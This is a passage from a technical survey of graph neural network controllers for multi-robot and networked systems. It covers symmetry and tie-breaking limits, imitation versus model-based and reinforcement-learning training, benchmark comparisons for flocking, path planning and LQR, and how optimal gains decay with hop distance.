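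The *Weisfeiler-Leman test*, an old procedure for checking whether two graphs differ, describes this limit exactly. As *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions* (2022) explains, every node starts with a colour that stands for its features. In each round, a node's new colour depends on its own colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours, and the procedure stops when the number of colours no longer grows. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) established the link to GNNs. Two nodes with the same final colour get the same output from every message-passing GNN, and a GNN with suitable functions can separate any two nodes whose final colours differ.

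The test also shows how far the shape of a network alone can distinguish robots. If all five robots on the line hold the value 1, the first round separates the two ends from the rest, because they have one neighbour each. The second round separates robot 3, whose neighbours both have two neighbours, from robots 2 and 4. Robot 3 can therefore become the leader. This requires a support matrix that preserves the number of neighbours. With the adjacency matrix, two rounds give $S^2x = (2, 3, 4, 3, 2)$, whereas averaging over neighbours gives 1 at every robot in every round.

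### How often ties occur

Exact ties are rare in irregular networks. *What can be computed in average anonymous networks?* (Rybicki, Verbitsky and Zhukovskii, 2026) proves that on almost all large random graphs, one round of messages is enough to give every node a unique identifier. Each node broadcasts only its number of neighbours, and the set of numbers it receives almost never matches another node's. The theorem assumes that any two nodes share a link with the same probability, independently of all other pairs, and that the number of neighbours grows with the network. Robots in a line, ring or grid formation do not meet these assumptions.

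Real robots are rarely exactly alike, but a small difference in the inputs usually gives a small difference in the actions. With $x = (5, 0, 0, 0, 5.01)$, the two ends output 6.25 and 6.2625. To send one robot left and the other right because of a 0.01 difference, the network would have to be extremely steep at that point, so it would react just as strongly to noise.

The Weisfeiler-Leman limit by itself seems to matter less. In *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, Zopf (2022) found that the test already identifies almost all graphs in most of the standard datasets examined. Those datasets are for prediction tasks, which don't require identical nodes to act differently. Morris and colleagues provide better evidence for control. They added tie-breakers to six existing methods for communicating agents, and these rarely helped on the two standard benchmarks but did help on two tasks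 they designed to need tie-breakers.

### Identifiers, random numbers and sampled actions

Giving every agent a unique identifier as input removes both limits. In *Drone Scatter*, one of the two new tasks, four drones search a featureless field for a hidden target. They have no GPS and see only the ground beneath them, so the best plan is to split up, even though their observations are identical. The table shows the average distance between drones for two of the methods. "Greedy" drones always take the highest-scoring action, and "sampled" drones draw actions from the probabilities the network outputs. Drones that moved entirely at random were an average of 5.8 apart.

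| Method | Actions | No addition | Identifiers | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | greedy | 7.7 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| IC3Net | sampled | 9.1 | 13.3 | 11.0 |
| CommNet | greedy | 8.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| CommNet | sampled | 11.3 | 12.1 | 8.7 |

Identifiers did best in every row, but they give up equivariance, because renumbering the drones can change their actions. Training also has to cover many numberings of the same situation, and ten robots can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways. Otherwise the network may learn behavior tied to particular identifiers. Morris and colleagues suspect this happened in their other new task, where identifiers gave less stable results than random numbers. A code with one position per robot also cannot represent an extra robot.

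Letting each agent draw a random number as an input is a compromise. No central authority has to hand out identifiers, and among 100 robots with 32-bit numbers the chance that any two match is about one in a million. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the benefit with triangles. A node normally can't tell where a message came from, but it can detect a triangle by recognising its own random number when it comes back after three hops. Any single run treats the agents differently, but the output probabilities don't depend on their labels. *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* (2020) describes this as invariance of the output's distribution.

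The other new task tested this ability. Simulated robots have to push either one large box, with eight robots attached, or two small ones, with four robots attached to each, and the two cases need different moves. Attached robots can communicate only with their neighbors, and the Weisfeiler-Leman test can't distinguish the two communication graphs. DGN, which has no memory, cleared 60% of the boxes without identifiers or random numbers, 76% with identifiers, and 96% when random numbers made up a quarter of each robot's input. The gains were smaller for the five methods with memory, whose robots can alternate between the two moves.

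Random inputs make learning slower and less reliable. In the benchmark Predator-Prey, the success rate of CommNet fell from 88% to 48% when a quarter of the input was random, and to 19% when three quarters were. A network may also learn to ignore the noise. Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, trained GNNs to decide whether a node belongs to a triangle. Accuracy was 75% with or without random inputs. It rose to 88% when they ran the network on two sets of random numbers at once and penalised any difference between the two last-layer results.

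That penalty suits questions with one right answer per node, but not Drone Scatter. If two identical drones have to fly in opposite directions, their actions must depend on the tie-breaker, and the penalty pushes that dependence towards zero. Without a tie-breaker, identical agents also stay tied in more powerful equivariant networks, such as those that compute on pairs or triples of nodes, even though these networks can get past the Weisfeiler-Leman limit.

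Sampling the actions can break ties without extra inputs. The method of Gao and colleagues samples each access point's channels from probabilities that the GNN sets. Two tied access points that each pick one of two channels at random clash half the time, so if they redraw after every clash they need two draws on average. Larger ties take longer to settle. If the four identical robots around a hub each go to the charger's one free place with probability one quarter, exactly one goes in 42% of attempts. The robots also have to remember the outcome, or the tie returns at the next step. Morris and colleagues attribute the success of their sampled drones to a combination of random actions, memory and each drone's observation of its own last action. A drone that always takes its highest-scoring action cannot break ties this way, so a controller trained with sampling can get stuck if engineers switch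 sampling off when they deploy it.

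## How are these controllers trained, and how close do they come to a central controller?

Researchers train a GNN's filter taps by imitating an expert controller, by following the gradient of the cost through a simulated model of the system, or by trial and error. The choice limits how well the controller can perform, because imitation has a disadvantage that the other two methods avoid.

### Copying an expert

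An *expert controller* is a controller, usually a central one, whose actions the GNN learns to reproduce. Gama and colleagues run the expert in simulation, record the states $X(t)$ it passes through and the actions $U^*(X(t))$ it takes, and look for the taps $\mathcal{H}$ that bring the GNN's actions closest to the recorded ones:

$$\min_{\mathcal{H}} \sum_{X(t) \in \mathcal{T}} \big\|\Phi(X(t); S, \mathcal{H}) - U^*(X(t))\big\|$$

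Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of recorded states. This method, *imitation learning*, is supervised learning with the expert's actions as labels. The problem is non-convex, so gradient descent may converge to suboptimal taps, as with any neural network.

The expert is used only in simulation, so it can be slow. In *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning*, Li, Gama and colleagues (2019) trained a network to copy a planner that they allowed up to 300 seconds per problem. The network chooses a robot's next move in about 2 milliseconds. The expert also doesn't have to be optimal. Gama and colleagues point out that even where nobody can find the best central controller, it is often easy to devise a central heuristic that beats the local ones.

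### Why copying has a floor

The expert uses the state of the whole network, while agent $i$ has only its local information $\mathcal{X}_i$. Two situations can look identical to the agent and still call for different expert actions, and the learner has to give one answer to both. If training minimises the squared error, the best answer is the expert's average action over all the situations that look like this one:

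$$\phi^*(\mathcal{X}_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_i^* \mid \mathcal{X}_i\right]$$

The remaining error is the variance of the expert's action given $\mathcal{X}_i$, which a bigger network or more data cannot reduce. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) describes the same effect for any learner that copies a better-informed teacher, and adds that the learner ends up strictly suboptimal.

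The line of three agents from the first section shows how much this can cost. Suppose again that the two end agents cannot see each other's numbers, and let the three numbers be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. An agent 1 that copies the central controller replaces $x_3$ by its average, which is zero, and uses $-0.375x_1 + 0.25x_2$, whereas its best rule, as an earlier section showed, is $-0.4x_1 + 0.25x_2$. The expected costs are:

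| Controller | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No action | 4 |
| Copy of the central controller | 1.3125 |
| Best rules with the same information | 1.30 |
| Central controller | 1.25 |

The copy's cost is 0.0625 higher than the central controller's. Missing information accounts for an unavoidable 0.05 of that gap. The other 0.0125 comes from copying a controller designed for teammates with full information.

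Copying can do much worse than this. Suppose the expert steers a robot one metre to the left or right of an obstacle, depending on congestion further ahead that the robot can't see. If both are equally common, the average action is to drive straight into the obstacle. A network that outputs probabilities avoids this by learning to go left half the time and right half the time, but its choice still can't depend on the congestion. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which is about language models, proves more generally that the best learner matches the expert's probabilities averaged over the hidden information. The loss it cannot remove equals the mutual information between the expert's action and the hidden information, which is one bit in the obstacle example.

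Flocking is a mild case. The velocity part of the expert's rule, $-\sum_j (v_i - v_j)$, equals $-N(v_i - \bar{v})$, where $\bar{v}$ is the team's average velocity. So if we ignore the acceleration limit, the average expert action is the one the rule gives for the robot's best estimate of $\bar{v}$, which is sensible. The collision part depends only on nearby robots.

*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) and *RAIL* (2026) remove the gap by training the teacher to act only on information that the learner will also have, so that the learner can copy it. This restriction has a drawback, since teachers with more information perform better and train faster. The older remedy is to copy the teacher first and then improve the learner with reinforcement learning. In a network system, a teacher with only local information would itself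 be a distributed controller, so the difficulty of training one would remain.

### States the expert never visits

Recordings of the expert also cover too narrow a range of states. The expert aligns a flock within a fraction of a second, so most recorded states show robots already flying together. When a learner's small errors make a few robots drift off, the flock enters a state unlike any in the recordings. The learner's next actions are then worse, and the robots drift further.

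In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published the standard remedy, an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The learner controls the system during data collection, and the expert labels every state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The training set then includes the states the learner's mistakes lead to, along with the expert's actions for recovering from them. This works when the expert is a formula or a program, which can label any simulated state.

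While collecting data, Tolstaya and colleagues use the expert's action with probability $\beta$ and the learner's otherwise. Starting from 1, $\beta$ falls by 0.7% after each trajectory until it reaches 0.5, which takes 99 of their 400 trajectories. *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* uses a similar schedule. Its expert assigns robots to goals with the Hungarian algorithm, which minimizes total distance, and places intermediate goals along straight lines. The GNN's own intermediate goals gradually replace the expert's during training.

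Full DAgger takes a lot of computation when the expert is slow. Li and colleagues therefore run the learner on 500 random training problems every four passes through the data, and call the expert only for those in which the robots fail to arrive in time. The expert solves the problem from where the robots got stuck, and the solution is added to the training set. The researchers leave other deviations uncorrected because a path can differ from the expert's and still be nearly as short.

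DAgger changes which states the learner trains on, but it does not remove the lower bound on imitation error, because the expert's labels still depend on information the learner cannot see.

### Descending the cost through a model

Gama and Sojoudi train the GNN without an expert. They have a linear model of the system, so they can simulate a run with the GNN in control, add up the cost, and calculate how the total would change if each tap were slightly different. A tap affects the action at step 0, which affects the state at step 1, which affects the cost and the action at step 1, and so on. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, accounts for all these effects. They train on 500 random starting states with runs of 50 steps.

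This method minimises the cost that the distributed controller incurs when every agent acts on limited information. In the three-agent example it would find $-0.4$, whereas copying finds $-0.375$. It needs an accurate, differentiable model, which may not exist for robots that collide or for links that appear and vanish abruptly. The problem is also non-convex when the controller is a GNN, so gradient descent may not reach the best taps.

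### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions and observes the reward, which can be the negative of the cost. The GNN outputs probabilities over actions, and after the system runs, training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic had predicted. This requires a system or simulator to experiment on, but no expert or model derivatives. Cao and Furieri, whose critics are compared in an earlier section, train stochastic GNN policies for distributed control this way.

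Gama and colleagues recommend imitation wherever a good expert exists because it needs fewer samples than reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues chose it for flocking for the same reason. If finding the central expert would take reinforcement learning, Gama and colleagues consider it better to train the GNN directly with reinforcement learning. In path finding, where experts are excellent, *Pairwise is Not Enough* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2026) cites recent comparisons in which imitation consistently beat reinforcement learning. That result is weak evidence about tasks for which nobody has a good expert.

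### Training is central even when execution is not

All three training methods usually run on one computer that holds every agent's data, partly because a central expert or a central critic needs the whole state. The critic in *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025) compares every agent with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of agents. The agents also share the same few coefficients (the taps), so the gradient contributions from every agent's errors have to be added together.

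Engineers can train a controller centrally before deployment, but central training becomes a handicap if the controller should adapt while it runs, because agents in the field have no access to the central expert's actions. Gama and colleagues suggest training by imitation first and continuing with distributed optimisation online. Song, Antsaklis and Lin (2025), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Distributed Optimal Control for Linear Networked Systems*, train a recurrent GNN online without any central computer. Like Gama and Sojoudi, they minimise the control cost by gradient descent and need no expert. The agents compute the gradients in a distributed way, and the optimiser draws on consensus methods, in which each agent keeps its own copy of the weights and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' copies.

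### Flocking

The flocking experiments of Gama and colleagues use 50 robots with a communication range of 2 metres. The training set has 400 recorded runs of the expert, each lasting 2 seconds (200 steps), and the test set has 20 new ones. The cost and the expert are the same as for the flock in the first section, and the expert's cost averages 52. The next table gives the cost of each learned controller as a multiple of the expert's. Gama and colleagues tried nine versions of each controller, with 16, 32 or 64 intermediate numbers per robot and two, three or four exchanges.

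| Controller | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear graph filter | 11 | 7 |
| GNN | 3.4 | 1.60 |
| Recurrent GNN | 2.7 | 1.48 |

The GNNs' performance depended mostly on how many intermediate numbers they used and little on how many exchanges they made. At the end of a run, the robots' velocities were within about 0.11 m/s of the team's average, under 4% of a typical flying speed of 3 m/s, so the learned controllers do align the flock. Most of their extra cost comes from taking longer to do so.

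Gama and colleagues label the expert's cost "optimal". The expert's rule was not derived by minimising this cost, but a rough calculation suggests that it comes close to the best possible. The robots start with velocities spread evenly between $-3$ and 3 m/s in each direction, and can change them by at most 0.1 m/s per step. If that limit applies to each direction separately, and every robot moves to the average velocity as fast as the limit allows, the cost is about 48. The extra 48% and 60% are therefore real losses compared with central control.

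Gama and colleagues attribute the linear filter's poor performance to Witsenhausen's result that the best distributed controller can be nonlinear. That result shows that a gap can exist, but it doesn't explain why the gap is a factor of five. The wide range of the inputs may matter as much. One of the sums in each robot's input grows with the inverse cube of the distance to a neighbour, so a neighbour at 0.1 metres contributes 1,000 and one at 1 metre contributes 1. A linear filter has to multiply both by the same coefficient, although the expert's acceleration never exceeds 10 m/s². The tanh in a GNN can flatten the large values.

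Tolstaya and colleagues compared their GNN with a central expert and with a simple local rule that uses the expert's formula with neighbours only. In tests on 100 robots with a communication range of 1 metre, the GNN's cost was usually between the other two. The GNN kept the flock together, while under the local rule the robots dispersed until the communication network broke apart. When the range was raised to 4 metres, the local rule had a lower cost than every GNN they had trained. They suspect the cause is the GNN's hand-picked inputs, which do not cut off distant neighbours. The GNN's advantage over the local rule in these tests depended on sparse communication.

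Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 20 robots the harder task of following a virtual leader past three obstacles as a flock. They tested each controller 20 times and stopped a run at any collision. They also separately tested the two halves of their controller, the delayed states and the neighbours' history.

| Controller | Runs completed | Error against the expert's action | Final velocity variance |
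|---|---|---|---|
| Central expert | 20 | – | 0.00 |
| Classical local rule (Olfati-Saber) | 17 | – | 0.02 |
| Delayed states only | 20 | 2.83 | 0.03 |
| Neighbours' history only | 20 | 2.11 | 0.02 |
| Both | 20 | 1.71 | 0.01 |

The action errors are large for robots that accelerate at no more than 10 m/s² in each direction, but all three learned controllers finished every run. The first controller's error was 65% higher than the last's, with hardly any visible effect on the outcome. Good control therefore does not require copying the expert's actions closely, and action error is a poor substitute for measuring the control cost. The task is also less local than it sounds, because every robot knows the leader's position and velocity, and a robot that can steer by the leader has less need to estimate the team's average velocity.

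### Path planning

In path planning, robots on a grid must each reach their own goal without colliding. At each step, a robot can move in one of four directions or stay put. Gama and colleagues use 10 robots on a 20 by 20 grid where obstacles fill 15% of the cells. The expert is Conflict-Based Search, a central algorithm that finds the shortest collision-free set of paths. It always succeeds but becomes slow as teams grow. Li and colleagues could not use it for more than 14 robots in dense surroundings.

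A test case counts as a failure if any robot misses its goal before the time limit. The table gives the best version of each controller, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Controller | Failed cases | Added travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear graph filter | 13% (±9) | 9.0% (±0.9) |
| GNN | 9% (±9) | 7.1% (±0.7) |
| Recurrent GNN | 10% (±9) | 7.8% (±0.8) |

The linear filter's failure rate is four percentage points higher than the GNN's, which is less than half a standard deviation. The difference in travel time is clearer, at about two standard deviations, but it amounts to two percentage points. One reason the differences are small is that only the communication in the "linear" controller is linear. Before communicating, each robot processes its view of the map with a five-layer convolutional network. The recurrent GNN was the most sensitive to its settings, and its worst version failed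 in 34% of cases. Gama and colleagues think that memory helps less here because the robots can finish all their exchanges before they move.

Li and colleagues had earlier obtained slightly better travel times on maps with 10% obstacles. The added travel time was 5.0% to 6.4% for teams of 4 to 12 robots, with the same number of robots in training and testing. In the remaining failures, typically two robots that want to swap places block each other, or a group keeps moving without making progress (a live-lock). A safety rule contributes by making a robot stay put whenever its chosen move would cause a collision, so robots that keep choosing conflicting moves stay where they are until time runs out. The symmetry described in the previous section makes this worse.

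### Linear-quadratic control

The comparison is cleanest for the linear-quadratic problem, because its central optimum is known exactly. Gama and Sojoudi measured a cost of 1.105 for the GNN, as an earlier section reported. On the same scale, the optimal central controller has a cost of 0.996, and a central neural network with 80,000 weights comes within a tenth of a percentage point of it. With no control the cost is 1.596, so the GNN achieves about four fifths of the cost reduction that the optimal central controller does.

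The GNN's control cost is therefore about 11% higher than the central controller's. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, but the lower bound doesn't determine how much, because even the best distributed controller may have a cost above the bound.

The GNN has no clear lead over the other distributed controllers on cost alone. With filters of order 4, its cost was 1.105, 1.135 and 1.120 for 16, 32 and 64 intermediate numbers per node. These differences follow no pattern and are larger than the 0.012 gap between the best GNN and the best linear filter.

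The GNN needs fewer weights than the separate networks, but not fewer than the linear filter needs. The filter has 320 weights, which spread one number per node over 64 intermediate numbers and then combine them again. With no nonlinearity in between, it is equivalent to a single filter with five taps, so five coefficients do almost as well as the GNN's 80 weights on this problem.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

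All the GNN results above, except those of Chen and colleagues, date from 2019 to 2022. The training method for flocking has hardly changed since. *Complex-Valued GNNs for Distributed Basis-Invariant Control of Planar Systems* (2026) still uses DAgger to imitate a controller that assumes all robots are linked to each other, and it uses the same inputs as Tolstaya and colleagues. *Learning Decentralized Swarms Using Rotation Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2025) shows a flock whose communication network breaks up under a classical local rule but stays connected under the GNN of Tolstaya and colleagues, even though that GNN was not trained on such starting positions. This is only one example, so it doesn't show how often the GNN succeeds.

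Path finding has changed much more, mainly because the experts improved. Newer central planners no longer take minutes. One of them, lacam3, solved most of the training problems of Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, within a second, with 16 to 32 robots per problem. They report that the leading search-based planners beat learned policies consistently and by a wide margin, even at scaling to large teams. They also cite a benchmark that found no clear advantage for learned methods over simple hand-written rules. Li and colleagues justified their GNN partly by the expert's slowness, and that argument is now much weaker. The case for a distributed controller now rests on situations where the robots cannot all reach a central computer, or where depending on one is too risky.

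Jain and colleagues instead use the GNN inside a central planner, so execution is no longer distributed. The GNN ranks each robot's possible next moves, and a search algorithm builds a complete plan from these rankings. If a robot is stuck in the same place with the same neighbours, the search goes back and ignores the GNN for that robot. In crowded settings, this method found better solutions than lacam3 in the same amount of time. Each new map requires 1,000 extra training problems and four to eight hours of further training.

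Among distributed policies, GNNs have been competitive with transformers. The strongest competing policy, MAPF-GPT, is a transformer with up to 85 million weights that learned by imitation from 3.75 million problems. The GNN in the hybrid planner trained on 21,000 problems, performed about as well as the leading learned policies, and ran faster.

The 2026 paper by Jain and colleagues beat the 85-million-parameter model with 1 million parameters and the same 21,000 problems. In ordinary graph attention, the weights a robot gives its neighbours' messages must add up to 1, so an important neighbour's weight shrinks as irrelevant ones are added. If the important neighbour has a score of 3 and the others have scores of 0, it gets a weight of 0.91 alongside two irrelevant neighbours but only 0.40 alongside thirty, though its score is unchanged. The new network first groups the neighbours by their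 position on the map, combines the messages within each group, and then weighs the groups against each other. The network is still local, because a robot can compute all of this from its neighbours' messages and positions.

This network's training also combines several of the methods above. It starts by imitating lacam3 and adds expert solutions where the network fails. Once the network succeeds in 80% of cases, the expert also corrects solutions that are more than 20% longer than the expert's. Reinforcement learning is used only at the end, to set how strongly each robot favours its most probable move.

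These policies have more information than the robots of 2019. Li and colleagues gave each robot a view of its surroundings and the direction of its goal. In both papers by Jain and colleagues, the input also includes the length of the shortest path to the goal from every cell in view, and computing that length requires the whole map. The robots communicate over up to 7 cells and the network has three layers, so information can cross 21 cells before each move. The training maps are 17 to 21 cells wide. At that size, a chain of robots can connect almost any two members of the team, so the policy is local mainly in that messages travel from neighbour to neighbour.

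In their 2025 work on MAST, Owerko and colleagues give two other reasons to use transformers. First, GNNs with many layers suffer from over-smoothing, in which repeated mixing makes the agents' numbers increasingly alike until they can no longer support different actions. Second, different radio hardware or more noise changes the communication graph, which may degrade a GNN trained on the old one.

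## How much is lost by looking only a few hops away?

The path-finding networks of Jain and colleagues can carry information across a whole training map before each move. In a national power grid or a swarm of thousands of robots, that would take dozens of rounds of messages, so a practical controller uses information from only a small part of the grid or swarm. The performance lost depends on how strongly distant agents affect the right action.

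### Networks that look the same to an agent

A GNN with reach $K$ and no memory computes an agent's action from the states and links in its $K$-hop neighbourhood. If two networks match on that neighbourhood and differ elsewhere, the agent acts the same way in both, whatever the filter taps are. When the right action differs between the two networks, the agent can at best compromise, like a learner imitating an expert that has more information.

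For example, suppose ten robots follow a leader in a line, and the leader turns left or right. If the reach is 2, robots 3 to 10 receive the same data in both cases at the moment of the turn. A recurrent GNN would pass information about the turn to robot 10 in ten steps. Without memory, the robots at the back can only react once the robots in front of them change course.

This can work, but it is slow. Suppose that at each step every robot moves its velocity halfway towards the mean of its neighbours' velocities. Robot 10 then takes about 410 steps to close 90% of the gap to the leader's new velocity. With 20 followers, the last robot takes about 1,650 steps. Doubling the length of the line quadruples this time, but only doubles the time a relayed message would take.

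Sometimes no number of hops is enough. Schmidt and Cui (2026), in *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, simulated an epidemic among 60 agents in 20 separate triangles. Five agents start infected, and each infects the rest of its triangle unless they vaccinate. Vaccination carries a large penalty and infection carries none, but there is a severe penalty if about a quarter of the triangles end up with two or more infected agents. If the five are in different triangles, the healthy agents there should vaccinate. If they are in only four triangles, the severe penalty can't occur and vaccination is a waste. A healthy agent with one infected and one healthy neighbour has the same neighbourhood in both cases, however many hops it looks, because no link leads out of its triangle.

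Schmidt and Cui's controller solves this task, but only because it averages a GNN's outputs over all the agents and sets their shared policy from the result. That is global pooling, so the controller is not distributed.

### Why distant agents often matter little

In the three-agent example from the first section, each agent shifts its number once, and the cost is the effort plus the squared differences between neighbours. If the line has no ends, the best action for agent $i$ is

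$$u_i = -0.553\,x_i + 0.447\sum_{d \ge 1} 0.382^{\,d}\,(x_{i-d} + x_{i+d})$$

The *gain* is the weight on another agent's state. It is 0.171 for a direct neighbour, 0.065 at two hops, 0.025 at three and 0.010 at four. Every agent on the line affects the best action, but those more than a few hops away have little effect.

Now let the agents use this formula only up to $K$ hops and ignore everyone further away. If the starting numbers are independent with equal variance, the cost rises by the following amounts:

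| Hops kept | Extra cost compared with the central optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
| 1 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.09% |

Each extra hop reduces the loss to about a seventh, although the gains fall only to 0.382 of their previous size. The loss falls faster because the cost is flat near its minimum, so a small error in the action raises the cost in proportion to the square of the error. On this line, the shortened rule is also a graph filter of order $K$, so the agents can run it with shared taps.

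Bamieh, Paganini and Dahleh (2002) showed in *Distributed Control of Spatially Invariant Systems* that controller gains decay exponentially with distance when a system's dynamics are the same at every point in space, as in long platoons of vehicles. The Fourier transform writes the state of such a system as a sum of waves. Because the dynamics are the same everywhere, each wave evolves independently, so the control problem splits into one small problem per wavelength. The resulting gains depend only on the displacement between two agents. Zhang, Li and Li (2022) point out in *On the Optimal Control of Network LQR with Spatially-Exponential Decaying Structure* that this Fourier argument works only for regular patterns such as grids and lattices.

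Extending the result to irregular networks took longer. Nader Motee and Ali Jadbabaie published a generalisation in 2008, but their proof contained an error, and only weaker forms of the main theorem survived. Shin, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Distributed Linear-Quadratic Regulator for Networked Systems*, proved exponential decay for linear-quadratic problems on any finite graph in which the dynamics and the cost couple only neighbours. If $g_{ij}$ is the gain from agent $j$'s state to agent $i$'s action, and $d(i,j)$ is their distance in hops, then

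$$\|g_{ij}\| \le \Upsilon\,\rho^{\,d(i,j)}, \qquad \rho < 1$$

The theorem requires that the system matrices are bounded and that every action has a cost. Some controller must also be able to bring the system to rest at a definite rate, and any motion that doesn't die out by itself must add to the cost.

The proof builds a graph with one node for each agent at each time step. Each node is coupled only to its neighbours in space and time, so the conditions for an optimal plan form a system of linear equations whose matrix has non-zero entries only between neighbours. The gains are entries of the inverse of this matrix, and they shrink as the distance between nodes grows, as long as the matrix is not close to singular.

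The endless line shows why. Its gains come from the inverse of $I + L$, where $L$ is the Laplacian, and this inverse can be written as a series in the adjacency matrix $A$:

$$(I+L)^{-1} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(I + \tfrac{A}{3} + \tfrac{A^2}{9} + \dots\right)$$

The power $A^k$ reaches $k$ hops, so only the terms from $k = d$ onwards can contribute to the gain between agents $d$ hops apart. Each term is at most two thirds the size of the one before, so that gain is at most $(2/3)^d$. At four hops this bound is 0.198, about 20 times the true gain.

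The decay comes from the conditions on the system, which limit how strongly an agent should react to a disturbance before it arrives. Shin and colleagues warn against attributing the decay to the time a disturbance takes to travel. The best action anticipates disturbances that have not yet arrived, so in a connected network even the most distant agent can affect that action from the start.

### Cutting the gains after K hops

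Shin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both analyse a controller that uses the optimal central gains up to $K$ hops and sets the rest to zero. The loss depends on how fast the gains shrink and on how many agents there are at each distance. Suppose the gain at distance $d$ is at most $0.5^d$. On a long line there are two agents at each distance, so the dropped gains add up to at most

$$2\sum_{d>K} 0.5^{\,d} = 2 \times 0.5^{K}$$

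This is 0.5 for $K=2$ and 0.125 for $K=4$. The table compares the line with a square grid and with a tree in which every agent has three neighbours.

| Network | Agents at distance $d$ | Bound for $K=2$ | $K=4$ | $K=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | $2$ | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| Grid | $4d$ | 4 | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| Tree | $3 \times 2^{d-1}$ | no limit | no limit | no limit |

On the tree, the number of agents doubles with each hop while the bound on the gain halves. Every distance adds 1.5 to the sum, so the sum grows with the depth of the tree for any $K$. Shin and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the number of agents at distance $d$ grows more slowly than any exponential in $d$. Then, once $K$ is large enough, the extra cost falls exponentially in $K$. The constants in this result don't depend on the number of agents if the assumptions hold with the same constants at every size.

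An unlimited bound doesn't prove that local control fails on trees. In the averaging example on the same tree, the true gains shrink to 0.293 of their size with each hop, faster than the number of agents grows. The gains dropped beyond two hops add up to 0.23, compared with 0.08 on the line, but this loss still shrinks with each hop added to the controller's reach.

The theorem's bound is too loose to help an engineer choose $K$. Its formula for $\rho$ depends on a single upper bound $L$ on the system matrices, a lower bound $\gamma$ on the penalty for control action, and a rate $\alpha$ at which some controller can stabilize the system. For the mild values $L = 1.5$ and $\gamma = \alpha = 0.5$, $\rho$ differs from 1 by only about $10^{-42}$, which guarantees essentially no decay over any real network. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds tend to be conservative. In their simulations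 of a building with $10 \times 10$ heating zones and a power grid with 118 nodes, the loss fell exponentially with $K$, and it fell faster when the actuators were stronger.

Zhang and colleagues allow weak direct coupling between distant agents, as long as it decays exponentially with distance. Their bound on the gains worsens slowly, with a power of the logarithm of the number of agents, and they don't know whether this is a real effect or a weakness of the proof.

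Neither result applies directly to a GNN. Like any masked gain, the shortened controller can treat every pair of agents differently, so a GNN may not be able to reproduce it on an irregular graph. The controller also needs fast messages, because it uses the current states of distant agents. *The role of communication delays in the optimal control of spatially invariant systems* (2025) adds delays to the setting of Bamieh and colleagues, mainly for the limits of a very high penalty on control effort and very short delays. However, the best local controller loses less than these bounds allow, because cutting the central gains is not the best way to use $K$ hops.

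### A system in which agent 1 needs agent 100

Local dynamics and a local cost are not enough to make the gains decay. Zhang and colleagues give an example with 100 agents in a line, where the cost simply adds up the squared states and actions:

$$x_i(t+1) = 1.1\,x_i(t) + u_i(t) + u_{i+1}(t)$$

The last agent has no $u_{i+1}$ term. Each state grows by 10% per step if no agent acts, and each action changes only two states. Yet many of the optimal gains that Zhang and colleagues computed between distant agents were far from zero.

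The alternating sum $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - \dots$ explains this. Every action except agent 1's moves two neighbouring states by the same amount, which cancels in the sum. The sum therefore grows by 10% per step until agent 1 acts. The other agents can pass an imbalance down the line towards agent 1, but an imbalance from agent 100 would grow by a factor of $1.1^{99}$, or about 12,500, on the way. It is much better for agent 1 to react to agent 100 immediately.

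With 0.9 instead of 1.1, an imbalance dies out without control, and the optimal gains decay with distance. Zhang and colleagues prove this decay for systems that are stable without control, and for unstable systems that some controller with decaying gains can stabilise at a definite rate.

Shin and colleagues give a design rule for networks in which only some agents have actuators. The network should consist of blocks that can each be stabilised separately, and each block should be able to cancel the effect of its neighbours in one step. In a building, this holds if each cluster of rooms has heaters that can stabilise it and the clusters touch only at heated rooms.

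### Does a short task need only a short reach?

Schmidt and Cui study large sparse networks in which an agent's next state and reward depend only on its own action and the states in its direct neighbourhood, and the task ends after $T$ steps. Their main theorem is that the optimal policy at time $t$ depends only on the $(T-t)$-hop neighbourhood, so with three steps left, an agent would need to look only three hops away.

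As a statement about all controllers, this is too strong. Put four agents in a line and give them the same averaging problem, with one step for the move and one for the final cost. Agent 1's best action is

$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{21}\left(-8x_1 + 5x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4\right)$$

Agent 4 is three hops away, although only two steps remain. Schmidt and Cui's proof covers the case where every agent acts on its direct neighbourhood alone, so an agent's future rewards depend only on states within $T-t$ hops. But an optimal controller also coordinates simultaneous actions, as Shin and colleagues' warning about anticipation implies, and the number of remaining steps doesn't limit how far that coordination extends.

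They also bound the loss from using only $k$ hops. Let $\Delta$ be the largest number of neighbours any agent has, and let $\alpha$ be the most that changing one state in an agent's direct neighbourhood can shift the probabilities of that agent's next state. If $\alpha\Delta^2 < 1$, the loss is at most proportional to $(\alpha\Delta^2)^k$.

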